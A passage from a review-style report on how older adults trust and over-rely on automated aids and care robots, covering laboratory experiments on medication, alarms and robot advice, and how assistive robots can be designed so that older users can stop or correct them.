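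The extra checking in the harvester experiment is easier to defend. When the alarm's errors were mostly false alarms, 10 of 60 alarms were false. Looking at the field first was sensible because it took less than a second on average, while acting on a false alarm meant losing an acre of crop. However, participants could not steer while looking, and older participants did worse at the steering task. When the errors were mostly missed deer, only 1 of 51 alarms was false, so there was much less to gain from checking.

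The calculation also shows why reliability figures from different experiments are hard to compare. The harvester alarm's 95.4% includes 179 intervals in which there was no deer and the alarm stayed silent. Without those intervals, it was right in 50 of 61 cases, or 82%, which is close to Leidheiser's aid. The luggage aid would be right about 76.5% of bags in the example above, but a machine that never raised an alarm would be right about 90% of them. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites earlier research finding that an aid can leave people worse off than no aid once its reliability drops below roughly 70 to 75%. A council buying fall detectors would do better to ask how many alarms turn out to be falls and how many falls raise no alarm.

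### Memory and workload

Ho and colleagues think several changes with age combine to make older people rely too much on machines. Working memory is central to their account. To judge whether a medication reminder is right, a person needs her own idea of the right dose and has to hold it in mind while she compares it with the reminder. She also has to remember the machine's earlier mistakes. If she can do neither, following the machine is easiest, and it usually turns out well.

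Leidheiser tested the role of working memory directly. The older group scored an average of 23 out of 75 for working memory, compared with 38 for the younger group. Older people with better scores also chose more accurately, and working memory accounted for 18% of the variation in their accuracy with a basic version of the aid and 11% with the ranked list. But it did not predict how much anyone's performance suffered when the ranked list was wrong. In related work from the same laboratory, older people with better working memory performed better than those with worse when an aid was correct, but all of them performed poorly when it was incorrect. Good working memory therefore seems to help older people use sound advice, but there is little sign that it protects them from bad advice.

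The results of Ho's medication experiment are also hard to explain by a lack of checking. The older participants looked at the automated system at least as much as the younger ones, so they were not complacent in the strict sense of checking too seldom, but they still made more errors because of the system. Ho and colleagues suggest that people who forget a value sooner have to look at it more often. If a dispenser's log shows that a woman opens its medicine list ten times a day, she may be checking carefully, or she may be unable to remember the list.

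Workload is the other main possible explanation. In 2005 Ho and colleagues found that age differences in over-reliance had appeared only in the two experiments where participants were under heavy load. Experiments with one or two simpler tasks had found none. They concluded that high workload was probably necessary for the difference to appear. This makes sense, because checking a machine is an additional task, and a person who is already at her limit will drop it first. But the conclusion rested on a handful of studies, and later results fit it only loosely. Leidheiser's participants had two tasks and a time limit, and the age groups did not differ in complacency. In the harvester experiment, where participants also did two tasks at once, older people relied on alarms less than younger people did.

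### When the machine does more of the work

The more of a task a machine takes over, the better people tend to perform while it works and the worse they tend to perform when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. People who stop doing a task lose track of it, which makes it harder for them to take it back. A medication dispenser, for example, takes over most of the work of managing tablets, including the choice of dose and time. After two years with one, a woman who used to sort her own pills may no longer know what some of them are for.

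One would expect the effect to be worse for older people, because they have less spare capacity to recover. Participants in Leidheiser's study used two versions of the aid, which allows a comparison. The basic version listed all nine pairs of units and left people to find the shortest distance themselves, while the other gave a ranked list with its best answer at the top.

| Share of correct choices | Younger adults | Older adults |
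|---|---|---|
| Basic list, aid right | 63% | 62% |
| Basic list, aid wrong | 40% | 39% |
| Ranked list, aid right | 80% | 73% |
| Ranked list, aid wrong | 44% | 44% |

With the ranked list, the gap in performance between trials where the aid was right and trials where it was wrong grew from 23 to 36 points among younger people and from 23 to 29 among older people. The gap was a little smaller for older people, but the difference between the age groups was not significant. The gap grew because people did better when the aid was right. They did no worse when it was wrong, so on these figures the more helpful aid did not harm performance.

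A later experiment in the same laboratory tested for the lumberjack effect in older people, using several levels of automation. Both age groups did worse when the automation failed, and older people were affected no more than younger people. The effect appeared only when the workload was low, which does not fit well with the theory that older people struggle mainly when they are overloaded. Perhaps people came to depend on the automation only when they had little else to do, but this is a guess.

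Another danger seems to affect all ages. In the harvester experiment, Sanchez made the alarm's final error the opposite of all the previous ones, so people who had spent an hour with false alarms met a deer that the alarm missed. The 140 participants, including 20 young farmers, caught 54% of the errors they were used to, but only 12% of them caught the final one. Similarly, a dispenser user who has learned to watch for jams after dealing with a dozen jammed sachets may be no better prepared for a sachet that comes out smoothly with the wrong tablet in it.

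### Experience and confidence

Ho and colleagues also cite experience as a reason. Many older people in 2005 had used computers less than younger people had, and knew less about how computers go wrong. But experience can either lower or raise reliance. Sanchez's farmers, aged 19 to 29, relied on the deer alarm less than other young adults did, possibly because a farmer treats any fault as a sign that a machine has broken down. Sanchez contrasts them with the airline pilots in an earlier experiment by Riley. Those pilots relied on a faulty aid more than students did, but their task was telling letters from numbers, where mistakes were far less serious than in a cockpit.

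Learning during the experiment may matter more than what people bring to it. Ho and colleagues describe work by Sanford and Maule in which participants watched three machines, one of which produced 60% of the faults. Younger adults came to check that machine first, while older adults did not change their routine. In Sanchez's longer task, older adults also adjusted, but later than younger adults. If this carries over to services, older users are least likely to know how a device tends to behave in their first weeks with it, so a follow-up visit then would be more useful than one six months later.

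The last mechanism is confidence in one's own judgement. Sanchez summarises experiments by Lee and Moray in which most people used an automatic controller when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in doing the job by hand. In *Algorithm, expert, or both?* (2025), an experiment on decisions with AI advice, participants made a decision, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and then saw the advice. For each point lower their confidence was, they were 0.49 percentage points more likely to change their decision, so a 20-point difference in confidence corresponds to a difference of about 10 percentage points.

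In the same experiment, reliance on the advice fell with age, by 0.36 percentage points a year. If that estimate is right, a 65-year-old would be about 14 percentage points less likely to follow the advice than a 25-year-old. This is a sizeable difference, and it goes against the usual claim that older people rely on automation too much. It is also the opposite of what we would expect if ageing lowered people's confidence. The participants got no feedback on their decisions, so the experiment can't show whether the older ones were right to rely on the advice less. Confidence also depends on the subject. A woman who has taken the same heart tablets for twenty years may be very sure of herself when the dispenser hands her a different one, but unsure when a council chatbot tells her which form to send.

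### What people say about trust and what they do

Much of the evidence on older people and machines consists of trust ratings, which are easier to collect than data on behaviour but often don't match how people behave. *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance* (Pak et al., 2012) compared versions of a diabetes decision aid with and without human-like features. The features affected trust mainly among younger adults, but they affected how much both age groups depended on the aid. The other experiments show similar mismatches.

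| Experiment | What participants said | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines (Ho and colleagues) | Older people trusted the computer more | Older people followed its errors more |
| Luggage (McCarley and colleagues) | Both groups judged the aid equally reliable | Only younger people detected threats better with it |
| Harvester (Sanchez) | Older people trusted the alarm more | Older people checked its alarms more |
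| Targets (Leidheiser) | Older people scored higher on a questionnaire about readiness to become complacent | The groups' complacency did not differ significantly |
| Diabetes (Pak et al.) | Human-like features changed mainly younger people's trust | The features changed dependence in both groups |

The older group's greater trust went with greater reliance only in the medicines experiment. Staff who measure trust in a service with a satisfaction survey would therefore learn little about whether its users catch mistakes.

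The harvester experiment suggests two reasons why ratings mislead. Sanchez thinks the older group rated the alarm highly because they had more to gain from help with two demanding tasks, but people can value help and still double-check it. Ratings also depend on when errors happen. When the errors all came in the second half-hour, the older group's trust was no longer higher than the younger group's, although the total number of errors was the same. An older user who rates a dispenser after a trouble-free month may therefore be rating its recent performance rather than its overall reliability.

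In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of age-related differences in trust*, Bailey and Leon pooled 38 data sets on trust in general, not reliance on automation, and found older adults somewhat more trusting than young ones, by 0.22 standard deviations. If trust follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen older person would be more trusting than a randomly chosen younger person about 56% of the time, so age is a poor predictor of how trusting any individual is. The gap was wider when the evidence about trustworthiness was neutral (0.31) or negative (0.33), and there was no clear gap when it was positive. The result for negative evidence is of some concern because people need to respond to such evidence to catch a faulty machine. It is unknown whether the pattern carries over from trust in people to trust in machines such as dispensers.

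Age differences in trust vary with the machine and with the question asked. In American opinion surveys that Rovira and colleagues review, 41% of older adults were very concerned about riding in a fully self-driving car, against 21% of younger adults. Rovira and colleagues instead used eight short stories about particular journeys, which varied whether the car worked, how risky the trip was and whether the driver had an impairment such as a broken foot. The 86 younger and 52 older participants did not differ in overall trust, but the younger ones lowered their trust more after a failure. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* (2022) examines trust in the signals that automated vehicles show to pedestrians. Older participants' average trust rating was 5.17, against 4.29 for younger participants. Across both groups, average trust rose while the signals worked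 and fell below its starting level after they malfunctioned.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are now reaching public services, and stated trust in them does not rise or fall steadily with age. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, showed 1,485 American adults aged 18 to 77 a simulated chatbot that answered 20 questions on health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, rated it least trustworthy. Those aged 43 to 57 rated it more trustworthy than average, and the oldest group, aged 58 to 77, did not differ clearly from the average. The youngest and oldest groups both rated individual answers as less accurate than the people in between did. Adding a spoken voice raised accuracy ratings slightly at every age.

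The sample is large, but the participants only clicked on questions that the researchers had written and then rated the answers, with no medicine to take or benefit to claim. They had also all used voice technology before, so the study leaves out the older people who would find a council's phone agent most strange. The earlier studies that Cohn and colleagues list also conflict. Younger people trusted voice assistants more than middle-aged people did, but trusted a simulated clinician less than older people did. In *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, a 2026 article from the MIT AgeLab, Yarza Navarro-Schär considers it an open question how over-trust and under-trust in AI vary with age, and the behavioural experiments described here give no reason to disagree.

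### Healthy volunteers and frail people over 80

The participants in these studies were unlike most people who receive home care. Sanchez screened older volunteers by telephone to check that they were in good health and had no condition that would affect their sight. Half of Leidheiser's older participants had a master's degree or a doctorate, two-thirds described their health as very good or excellent, and the analysis left out anyone who scored too low on a set of sums. Neither study included anyone over 75. Rovira and colleagues' older participants all lived independently, and they read about a machine instead of using one. These choices were reasonable for studying normal ageing, since illness would have blurred the comparison, but they also excluded many of the people for whom councils buy dispensers.

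Frail people have so little physical reserve that a minor infection or a new drug can suddenly impair their strength, balance or thinking. They may check a machine well one day and not at all a few days later. Experiments with healthy volunteers can't show how often this happens, or whether frail people would follow the machine blindly or ignore it on a bad day. Sanchez was right to exclude an older participant who dozed off during the experiment, but a home care service has to plan for such users.

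Errors were also unusually easy to learn from in the laboratory, because the word "collision" appeared on the screen whenever somebody hit a deer. A woman who takes a discontinued blood-pressure tablet gets no such message. If she feels dizzy an hour later, she may blame the heat. Volunteers who disagreed with the aid risked only an imaginary acre of crop, but a person who depends on a service may worry that she will lose her help if she complains.

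A study that compares age groups at one moment also can't separate the effects of ageing from those of having grown up with different machines. Sanchez's older participants, who were 65 to 75 in 2006, would now be about 85 to 95. They belong to the same generation as today's oldest service users, but they were two decades younger when Sanchez tested them. People now aged 70 have had far more practice with computers, and nobody yet knows how they will deal with automation when they are frail.

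Honeywell ran a field trial in 2003 that came closer to real conditions, putting a monitoring and reminder system into the homes of eleven older people for several months. Most of them kept checking its reports every day, though nobody had asked them to. One woman took her medicine half an hour early, one minute outside the period the system allowed, and it reminded her to take it anyway. The system was working as designed, but it seemed wrong to her, and at least one user told the researchers that she didn't trust it. The system phoned people with a reminder only if they hadn't already taken their tablets. Those who had responded to this arrangement seemed to keep managing for themselves in the two weeks after the researchers switched the reminders off, although eleven homes are too few to be sure.

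A short test in a user's own kitchen would be more informative about her than the average for her age group. A nurse could show the 82-year-old woman a sachet with one tablet too many and ask what she would do. If she says she would take whatever the machine gives her, somebody else has to check the roll of sachets.

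## Do people follow a care robot when it may be wrong?

An older woman who would question an extra tablet in a sachet might take it without question if a robot told her to. In experiments, people have often gone along with a robot that contradicted what they remembered or had just misled them. But few of these experiments tested older people with a robot that was actually wrong, and most recorded only what participants said they would do.

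### The robot's time or the remembered time

*Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025) studied what people would do when a care robot and its user disagree about when to take a medicine. Participants watched a video of a talking robot that manages a family's health, filmed from the user's point of view, and imagined themselves as the user. The robot announces that it is 4 pm and time for the user's medication, but the user remembers that it is due at 5 pm. Of the 176 participants, 113 said they would take the medicine at 4 pm and 53 at 5 pm. One would not take it, and nine gave some other answer.

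Each participant saw one of four versions. In two, the robot used its records to explain the conflict, and these pointed to a change made on an iPad through the family's shared account. In the other two, it gave the time without explanation. The robot was also either curt or sociable, with greetings, gestures, sympathy and references to earlier conversations.

The explanation changed what participants thought had caused the conflict. Without it, 50% attributed the conflict to the user, usually to a faulty memory, and 5% thought somebody else had altered the robot's information. With it, 22% attributed the conflict to the user and 35% thought somebody else had altered the information. Participants' beliefs about the cause were closely related to their choices.

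| Most likely reason, according to the participant | Participants | Chose the robot's time |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own mistake | 63 | 55 (87%) |
| A clock change | 16 | 10 (63%) |
| A fault in the robot or its settings | 35 | 16 (46%) |
| Somebody else changed the information | 35 | 12 (34%) |

Nearly half of those who blamed the robot would still have followed it. But participants chose a time before giving a reason, so some may have picked a reason to fit their choice.

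Wang and colleagues found that the explanation had no significant effect on the choice itself. Among the 166 people who chose one of the two times, 73% followed the robot when it gave no explanation and 63% when it gave one. In groups of 83, a gap of that size could easily be chance, but the study was also too small to rule out a useful effect. The results are compatible with anything from a slight increase in the share who followed the robot to a drop of about 25 percentage points. A study would need nearly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point gap. People followed the sociable robot slightly more often than the curt one (74% against 62%), but this difference was not significant either.

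Wang and colleagues interpret the results as a tendency to overtrust robots, but their design cannot establish this because the video never reveals which time is right. A doctor might have changed the schedule, and a written record is often better than memory, so it could be sensible to rely on the robot and choose four o'clock. It was probably best to call someone who could check, but participants could suggest this only under "other". They also had no memory of their own to defend, because the five o'clock dose belonged to a fictional user. Their mean age was 41, so the study is not evidence about older users. An older person who has begun to forget things may be quicker to doubt herself, or she may be more certain of her own daily routine than participants could be of a stranger's.

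### A robot adviser for people over 60

Giorgi, Minutolo and colleagues (2023), in *I am Robot, Your Health Adviser for Older Adults*, recruited 30 people aged 60 to 80. Each participant sat with NAO, a humanoid robot a little under 60 cm tall, in a laboratory furnished as a living room. An actor playing a pharmacy dispenser asked about their recent symptoms, handed over two boxes of supplements and introduced the robot as a professional health adviser. Participants then asked the robot about the supplements. Afterwards, the robot recommended a third supplement, which the dispenser had not supplied, to half of them.

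Before and after the session, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether they would trust a robot's advice on supplements. The ratings hardly changed in either group, even when the robot recommended more than the human had. With 15 people in each group, though, the study could have missed a moderate change.

The evidence on compliance, meaning whether people do what the robot recommends, comes only from the 15 who heard the additional recommendation. All of them asked for more information about the third supplement. Nobody took it, because the dispenser had told them not to swallow anything. Instead, they rated whether they would have taken it if it had been real. Their average answer was above the midpoint of the scale, as was their average trust in the advice, and few felt uncomfortable with a robot giving it. The paper's summary states that higher trust resulted in higher compliance,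 but Giorgi and colleagues did not test that relationship because the group was too small.

These results show deference, which is accepting another's judgement over one's own or someone else's. They don't show that older people follow a robot when it is wrong, since the advice wasn't false. The robot drew its answers from a closed set of information based on National Health Service guidance, and the third supplement matched symptoms the participant had reported. The dispenser had also told participants to seek the robot's guidance, so those who accepted the robot's recommendation were partly following the dispenser.

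Participants were more cautious about serious medicines. Giorgi and colleagues asked whether they would trust a robot's advice on their whole medication plan, including drugs for severe illness. Among those who had received only information, the average rating fell from 4.47 before the session to 3.53 afterwards. Among those who had also received a recommendation, it fell by about half a point, which was not a statistically significant change. The two falls did not differ significantly, so the results do not clearly support Giorgi and colleagues' suggestion that the recommendation protected trust. It is safer to conclude that a conversation about vitamins made people somewhat less willing to trust a robot's advice on stronger drugs.

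### When the robot names the wrong pill

An earlier pilot by the same group, *Friendly but Faulty* (Giorgi, Tirotto and colleagues, 2022), did include an error. The researchers put a blue pill labelled "daytime" and a red pill labelled "night-time" in front of 17 people, most of them over 60. With ten of them, the robot said it was time for the daytime supplement but pointed to the red pill. It asked whether the instruction was clear, then corrected itself. The robot acted warmly towards some participants, offering a handshake and bowing with a hand on its chest when it apologised, and impersonally towards others.

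In a pilot study, average trust in a robot that made no error was 4.11 on a five-point scale if the robot was warm and 3.33 if it was cold. After an error, the averages were 3.12 and 3.11, so warmth went with higher trust only when the robot got the pill right. *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services*, a 2025 review, relies on this pilot when it concludes that reliability matters more than human-like qualities in sensitive tasks such as medication. That may well be true, but the pilot's four groups had only three to six people each.

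Some participants did not welcome the friendliness either. The robot offered seven participants a handshake, but only three touched its hand, and one of them complained that its fingers were hard and cold. An 83-year-old woman who met the impersonal robot found it intimidating and "irrelevant to my intellectual process of decision-making".

The pilot measured trust after the robot corrected a mistake, but did not test whether anyone would have swallowed the red pill. Participants knew in advance which pill was which and could see the labels, and the robot corrected itself almost at once. A person at home with an unmarked tablet has none of these advantages. Trust was lower in the pilot when the robot was visibly wrong, but it did not fall in the later study when the robot only went beyond the dispenser's advice. If people lose trust mainly when they notice a mistake, they will continue to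 trust a robot after an error they cannot see.

### The evacuation robot

The best-known experiment on following a faulty robot comes from outside care. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had a robot guide each participant in calm conditions, well for half of them and badly for the rest. The researchers then released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those it had just guided badly.

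This surprised the researchers. In their earlier virtual studies, where people were in no physical danger, participants had not followed a faulty robot (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021, *The Development of Overtrust*). According to CBS News, the researchers thought that participants saw the robot as an authority figure and were more willing to trust it under stress. Ullrich and colleagues add that a frightened person may be glad to share responsibility for a bad outcome.

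Being in an experiment may also have made people more willing to follow the robot. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* (Gul, Turner and Fuentes, 2025) describes an experiment in which people followed a robot partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part and saw it as an extension of the researchers. Volunteers in a smoky corridor could likewise have assumed that no university would let its robot lead them into a fire. That would make their behaviour less foolish. The same kind of assumption may still matter in care, because an older person could believe that a council would never send her an unsafe robot.

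Later work has not settled how general the result is. Nayyar and Wagner (2023), in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, report that people in their earlier simulations often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, studied 14 people in a physical evacuation, but their aim was to predict how evacuees move. Wagner, who worked on the original experiment, still concluded in a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, that people tend to overtrust robots in evacuations. Even if he is right, the finding may not apply to care robots, because a person who doubts a tablet can usually wait and ring someone, whereas an evacuee has only seconds to decide.

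### A body, a voice and an introduction

A robot may be harder to refuse than a screen. People tend to treat a machine that has a body and talks as a social partner, and ignoring someone who looks at you and waits for an answer feels rude. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments that fit this explanation. In one, people were more likely to carry out an unusual request from a robot in the room than from the same robot on video. In another, they followed suggestions more when the robot used gaze, gestures and closeness as well as its voice. A spoken instruction may also be harder for some older users to check, because it leaves nothing written to compare with the label.

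Haring and colleagues' own experiments found much less. In the first, 60 adults with an average age of about 21 searched blurry radar images for military vehicles. When they asked to stop, a coach urged them to continue. The coach was a person, a NAO robot or a disguised robot vacuum cleaner, and was either in the room or on live video. A second experiment added another robot and recruited people accustomed to a strict chain of command. Participants obeyed robots for up to 11 minutes, though they obeyed the human more. Physical presence and human-like appearance had only weak effects. The first experiment had ten people per version of the coach, so it could have missed modest differences. Continuing a dull task on request is also easier to justify than taking a tablet one believes is wrong.

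In studies of attitudes, older people favour sociable robots. In an online survey reported in *Exploring Social and Assistive Domestic Robots for Older Adults* (Kadylak, Bayles and Rogers, 2021), older adults rated robots with more social abilities as more trustworthy. In *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction*, which used robots without a human shape, 86% of participants who met the robot in person agreed that it was trustworthy, compared with 73% of those who watched a video. Agreement was 83% among older adults and 76% among younger adults. Both studies measured ratings, and in experiments with other automated aids, ratings were poor predictors of what people of any age did.

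People may be more likely to follow a robot if someone with authority introduces it and vouches for it. Giorgi and colleagues had the dispenser call the robot a professional adviser for this reason, but every participant heard the same introduction, so the study cannot show what difference it made.

One experiment with chatbots suggests the opposite. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, showed 61 community health workers in rural India the same health advice in four styles. The workers liked stories from fellow workers best, but often trusted that chatbot even when it was wrong. They liked the formal voice of the health department least, but it prompted them to pause and cross-check the advice. These workers had training and knew the department from experience, so they had grounds to question it. A frail patient may have neither the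 training nor the experience, and a bureaucratic tone is different from a trusted nurse's personal recommendation. Until someone tests this with care robots, a nurse who installs one would do better to explain what it can get wrong than to call it an expert.

### The missing experiment

An experiment that studied frail older users at home for several months, with a robot that makes real errors, would answer this question for care services. Gul and colleagues reviewed 47 studies of trust in assistive robots, published between 2013 and 2024, and found none that met all these conditions. Most used questionnaires or interviews, and many recruited healthy older people. Only five had participants deal directly with a robot in a home, with 40 participants in total. A laboratory study of feeding and bathing robots came closer because the robots sometimes made deliberate mistakes and the older participants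 had an average age of 82, but it had only 19 participants, some of them young.

Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine a four-week safari during which a robot fed their cat at home. Each day, participants chose between an enjoyable trip and a dull drive to check on the cat. They checked less as the robot kept working. In the fourth week it failed for three days in a row, and the cat died if its owner had not checked. Participants' own good experience with the robot affected their trust more than a demonstration of its skill or other people's reports. The cat was imaginary and the four weeks passed in one sitting, so the study cannot show how people behave once they are used to a real robot. But people could also come to check a medication robot less after it has been right for months.

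Real robots also make more kinds of errors than pointing at a red pill. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026) describes conversations between older Swedish adults and a robot running GPT-3.5, a language model that is now several generations old. The robot interrupted people, repeated itself, became incoherent and gave outdated information. A user who is interrupted can tell that something is wrong, but fluent speech gives no sign that the advice is outdated. Better language models will make the obvious faults rarer.

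Such an experiment would be difficult because serious errors should be rare. If a robot gave one wrong instruction in every thousand, fifty people taking two doses a day would receive only about 18 wrong instructions among 18,000 in six months. Researchers could not ethically add errors to instructions about heart tablets. They could use harmless vitamins instead, with participants who had agreed beforehand to occasional mistakes, and have a nurse watch remotely. They would need to record whether each person took the vitamin, refused it or rang someone, both in the first weeks and after several months.

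The robot should also sometimes give a surprising but correct instruction, because otherwise a user who refuses everything unexpected would look careful.

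## How can a robot be built so that an older person can stop or correct it?

An older person can refuse a vitamin that a robot recommends just by leaving it on the table. But if the robot is already moving or has its arms around her, she has to make it stop. To do that, she has to notice that something is wrong, understand what is happening, decide to intervene, reach a control, use it in time, and see that it worked.

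Suppose Henrik, who is 79, has a robot that helps him out of his armchair. One morning it starts to lift him before he has both feet on the floor. He has to feel that he is slipping, realise the robot won't correct itself, and decide to interrupt it. Then he has to press a button or say a word before he loses his balance, and be able to tell that the lift has stopped. Stopping the robot leaves him half out of the chair, so he also needs a way to override it, such as telling it to lower him.

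Small failure rates add up over six steps. If 95% of the people who reach each step complete it, only about 74% (0.95⁶) complete all six. For 99% to complete all six, about 99.8% must succeed at each step. A manufacturer that checks only whether people can press the button leaves most of the steps untested.

### Noticing, understanding and deciding

Whether a person can perceive a robot's warning depends on their posture as well as their eyesight and hearing. *The Design of On-Body Robots for Older Adults* (Antony, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) describes design workshops with 13 people aged 66 to 84 about small robots that travel over the wearer's body. One group designed a robot that coaches physiotherapy exercises and at first wanted it to guide them with lights. When they acted out the exercises with a plastic replica, they couldn't see the replica in some positions, so they switched to signals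 they could feel. A 76-year-old participant concluded that a robot needs more than one way of communicating.

Studies covered by the review *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* support combining voice with visible signals, and giving continuous feedback rather than occasional messages so that people stay aware of what the robot is doing. According to the same review, older people may misread the emotions a robot displays, so a worried face would be a poor alarm. More signals are not always better. Antony and colleagues' participants worried about sensory overload, and someone who hears a chime every minute will probably stop listening for an important one.

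A person can understand a robot's signal only if it makes clear what the robot is about to do. A red light on Henrik's robot could mean a low battery, an obstacle or a lift in progress. "I am going to lift you now" is clearer, and it comes before the movement. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires machines designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy to communicate, where relevant, what they are going to do and why, in a way their operators can understand. Understanding may still not lead to action. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, an explanation had no clear effect on whether people followed the robot.

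People may also hesitate because they don't know what will happen after they stop the machine. Henrik might fear that the robot will drop him, or that he will have to set it up again from the beginning. A 69-year-old in the workshops suggested that the robot should stop immediately when the user asks, and only then ask whether to change the exercise or end the session. This would make the decision easier because Henrik could stop the lift before working out what the robot should do instead. The design is sensible, but it rests on what participants said they wanted. A researcher remotely controlled the robot they tried on, and the workshops did not test whether anyone could stop it in an emergency.

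### Buttons, voices, wristbands and pulling away

Ajaykumar and Huang (2023), in *Older Adults' Task Preferences for Robot Assistance in the Home*, interviewed 11 people aged 67 to 94 where they lived. Participants described trouble with balance, bending, gripping, seeing and hearing. Some had given up activities, including playing games on a phone that was awkward to hold. Most were in fairly good health, so these problems are likely to be more common among people who receive home care. Some participants would be unable to reach a stop button near the floor, and one in a phone app would be little easier for them to use.

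Each type of control depends on different abilities, and fails in different ways.

| Control | What the user needs | How it can fail | What designers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the robot | Sight, reach and a little strength | The robot is across the room or has its back to the user | Put large raised buttons on several sides that a fist or elbow can press |
| Voice | Clear speech and a word that comes to mind | The television is on, the voice is weak or the internet connection drops | Accept several words and recognise them on the robot itself |
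| Worn control | The habit of wearing it | It is on the bedside table or its battery is flat | Make it waterproof and give a warning when it is out of range |
| Gesture | A free arm in view of the robot's sensors | The robot misses it or reacts to an ordinary movement | Use one large, simple gesture |
| Pulling away | Some strength and balance | The robot can't tell a refusal from a stumble | Stop pushing but keep supporting the person |

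Antony and colleagues' participants thought of most of these methods themselves. They suggested touching two fingers together, tapping, pressing or slapping the robot, and using a remote control in some situations. They preferred ordinary conversation to fixed commands. Users then don't have to remember a special word, but the robot is more likely to misunderstand them, and might stop when a man says "stop it" to his dog. Participants also pointed out that older people often mislay small devices, which is a drawback of a loose remote control.

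Designers can reduce the harm from such mistakes by making the robot easier to stop than to start. A robot fetching a newspaper can stop at any sound resembling "stop" and require a deliberate action to start again, because an unnecessary stop only delays the newspaper by a few seconds. This works less well when the robot is lifting someone to their feet, because a false stop leaves them half standing.

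A second control helps most if it depends on a different ability. Suppose that 10 of every 100 users can't work the button and 10 can't make the voice control understand them. If the two problems were unrelated, only about one person in a hundred would be unable to use either. But a stroke can weaken both the hand and the voice. If five of the 100 have both problems, adding the voice control lowers the failure rate only from 10% to 5%. Manufacturers should count how many users can operate at least one of the controls, because separate success rates for each control don't show this.

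When a robot is touching someone, pulling away is the most natural way to refuse and probably the hardest to interpret. *The case for an intervention scale to design the balance of authority* (Van Maris, Sumpter and colleagues, 2021) describes a person and an assistive robot as collaborating within a single system, which raises the question of which of them has overall control in each situation. A person who jerks an arm back while being lifted may be refusing the lift or may be falling. Letting go would be right if they are refusing but dangerous if they are falling. The robot can avoid guessing if it stops lifting, keeps holding the person's weight and asks whether they want to sit down.

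### Stopping in time

Reactions generally slow with age, and a robot keeps moving while the person notices a problem, decides to stop it and finds the control. The distance it covers is its speed multiplied by the time before the control takes effect, plus its braking distance. Suppose an older woman needs two seconds to notice that a robot is heading for her walking stick, one to decide to stop it, and two to find the button. At half a metre per second, the robot would travel 2.5 metres before it started to brake, which is most of the way across a small room. At 0.2 metres per second, it would travel one metre.

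Slowing the robot down therefore gives every user more time to react. The robot can also divide a task into stages and pause between them. Henrik's robot could touch his back and wait, then bring him forward and wait again, so that he can object while he is still safely seated. Both methods make the task take longer, which will irritate some users.

The robot also has to stay stopped, and the person has to know that the stop worked. If the same button both stops and restarts the robot, someone with a tremor may press it twice and set the robot moving again. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop must stay in force until someone deliberately releases it, and releasing it may only allow a restart, not cause one. The Regulation leaves the choice of confirmation signal largely to the designer. A short spoken message and a steady light would suit most people, and a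 robot in contact with the body could add a distinct vibration.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

The simplest way to stop a motor is to cut its power. This is safe for a robot vacuum cleaner, but a robot that is carrying part of someone's weight may drop them. If the arms of Henrik's robot went limp halfway through a lift, he would fall. A motorised walking frame can pitch its user over the handles if its wheels lock suddenly, or roll away from her if they turn freely.

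Engineers can make the machine slow down in a controlled way and cut the power only once a brake is holding the load. This suits a hoist with a good mechanical brake. The motors can also stay on and hold the position, which may be better for arms that have to adjust to a person's shifting weight. The machine then needs a way to detect unwanted movement and a separate brake that holds the load if the electricity fails.

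The Machinery Regulation allows for both. A normal stop must bring the machine safely to a complete halt and then cut the power to its motors. If the power has to stay on for operational reasons, the machine must monitor and maintain the stopped state. An emergency stop must work as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and where necessary it must trigger protective movements or allow someone to trigger them. For Henrik, a protective movement could mean slowly lowering him into the chair. A power or network failure must not create a hazard, and the machine must not drop anything it is holding.

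A hoist that halts safely can still leave someone in a sling above the bed. The Regulation requires the manufacturer's instructions to cover the "immediate and gentle rescue of persons", which for a hoist would mean a way to lower the sling by hand. An older person who lives alone may be unable to do this from inside the sling, so the service also has to plan for someone to come and help.

The Regulation has extra rules for machines that lift people. The person being lifted must generally be able to control the movement up and down, and that control must take priority over any other except the emergency stop. It must normally be a hold-to-run control, which moves the machine only while someone keeps pressing it. If the person faints or lets go in alarm, the lift stops without anyone having to find another button. However, a person with painful fingers may be unable to press for a full minute,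 and the lift will halt each time the hand tires. A wide pad that responds to the weight of a forearm would let more people use this kind of control.

### What should the robot do when nobody answers?

A robot that asks for permission needs a rule for what to do if it gets no reply. Silence may mean that the person agrees, but she may also be asleep, have missed the question or still be thinking. One of Ajaykumar and Huang's participants, aged 74, wanted a robot to work only when she told it to, because it might come back five minutes later and find her asleep in her chair.

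A robot's default when a person is silent should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Let *p* be the chance that the silent person would have refused, *H* the harm of acting against her wishes, and *W* the harm of waiting when she would have agreed. Acting does less harm on average than waiting only if *pH* < (1 − *p*)*W*, or *p* < *W* / (*H* + *W*). If an unwanted lift is 20 times as bad as a delayed one, the robot should lift a silent person only if the chance that she would have refused is below about 5%. If she may be asleep, the chance is surely higher than that. After a fall, waiting could be 50 times as bad as an unwanted call for help, so the robot should call unless it is about 98% certain that she would refuse.

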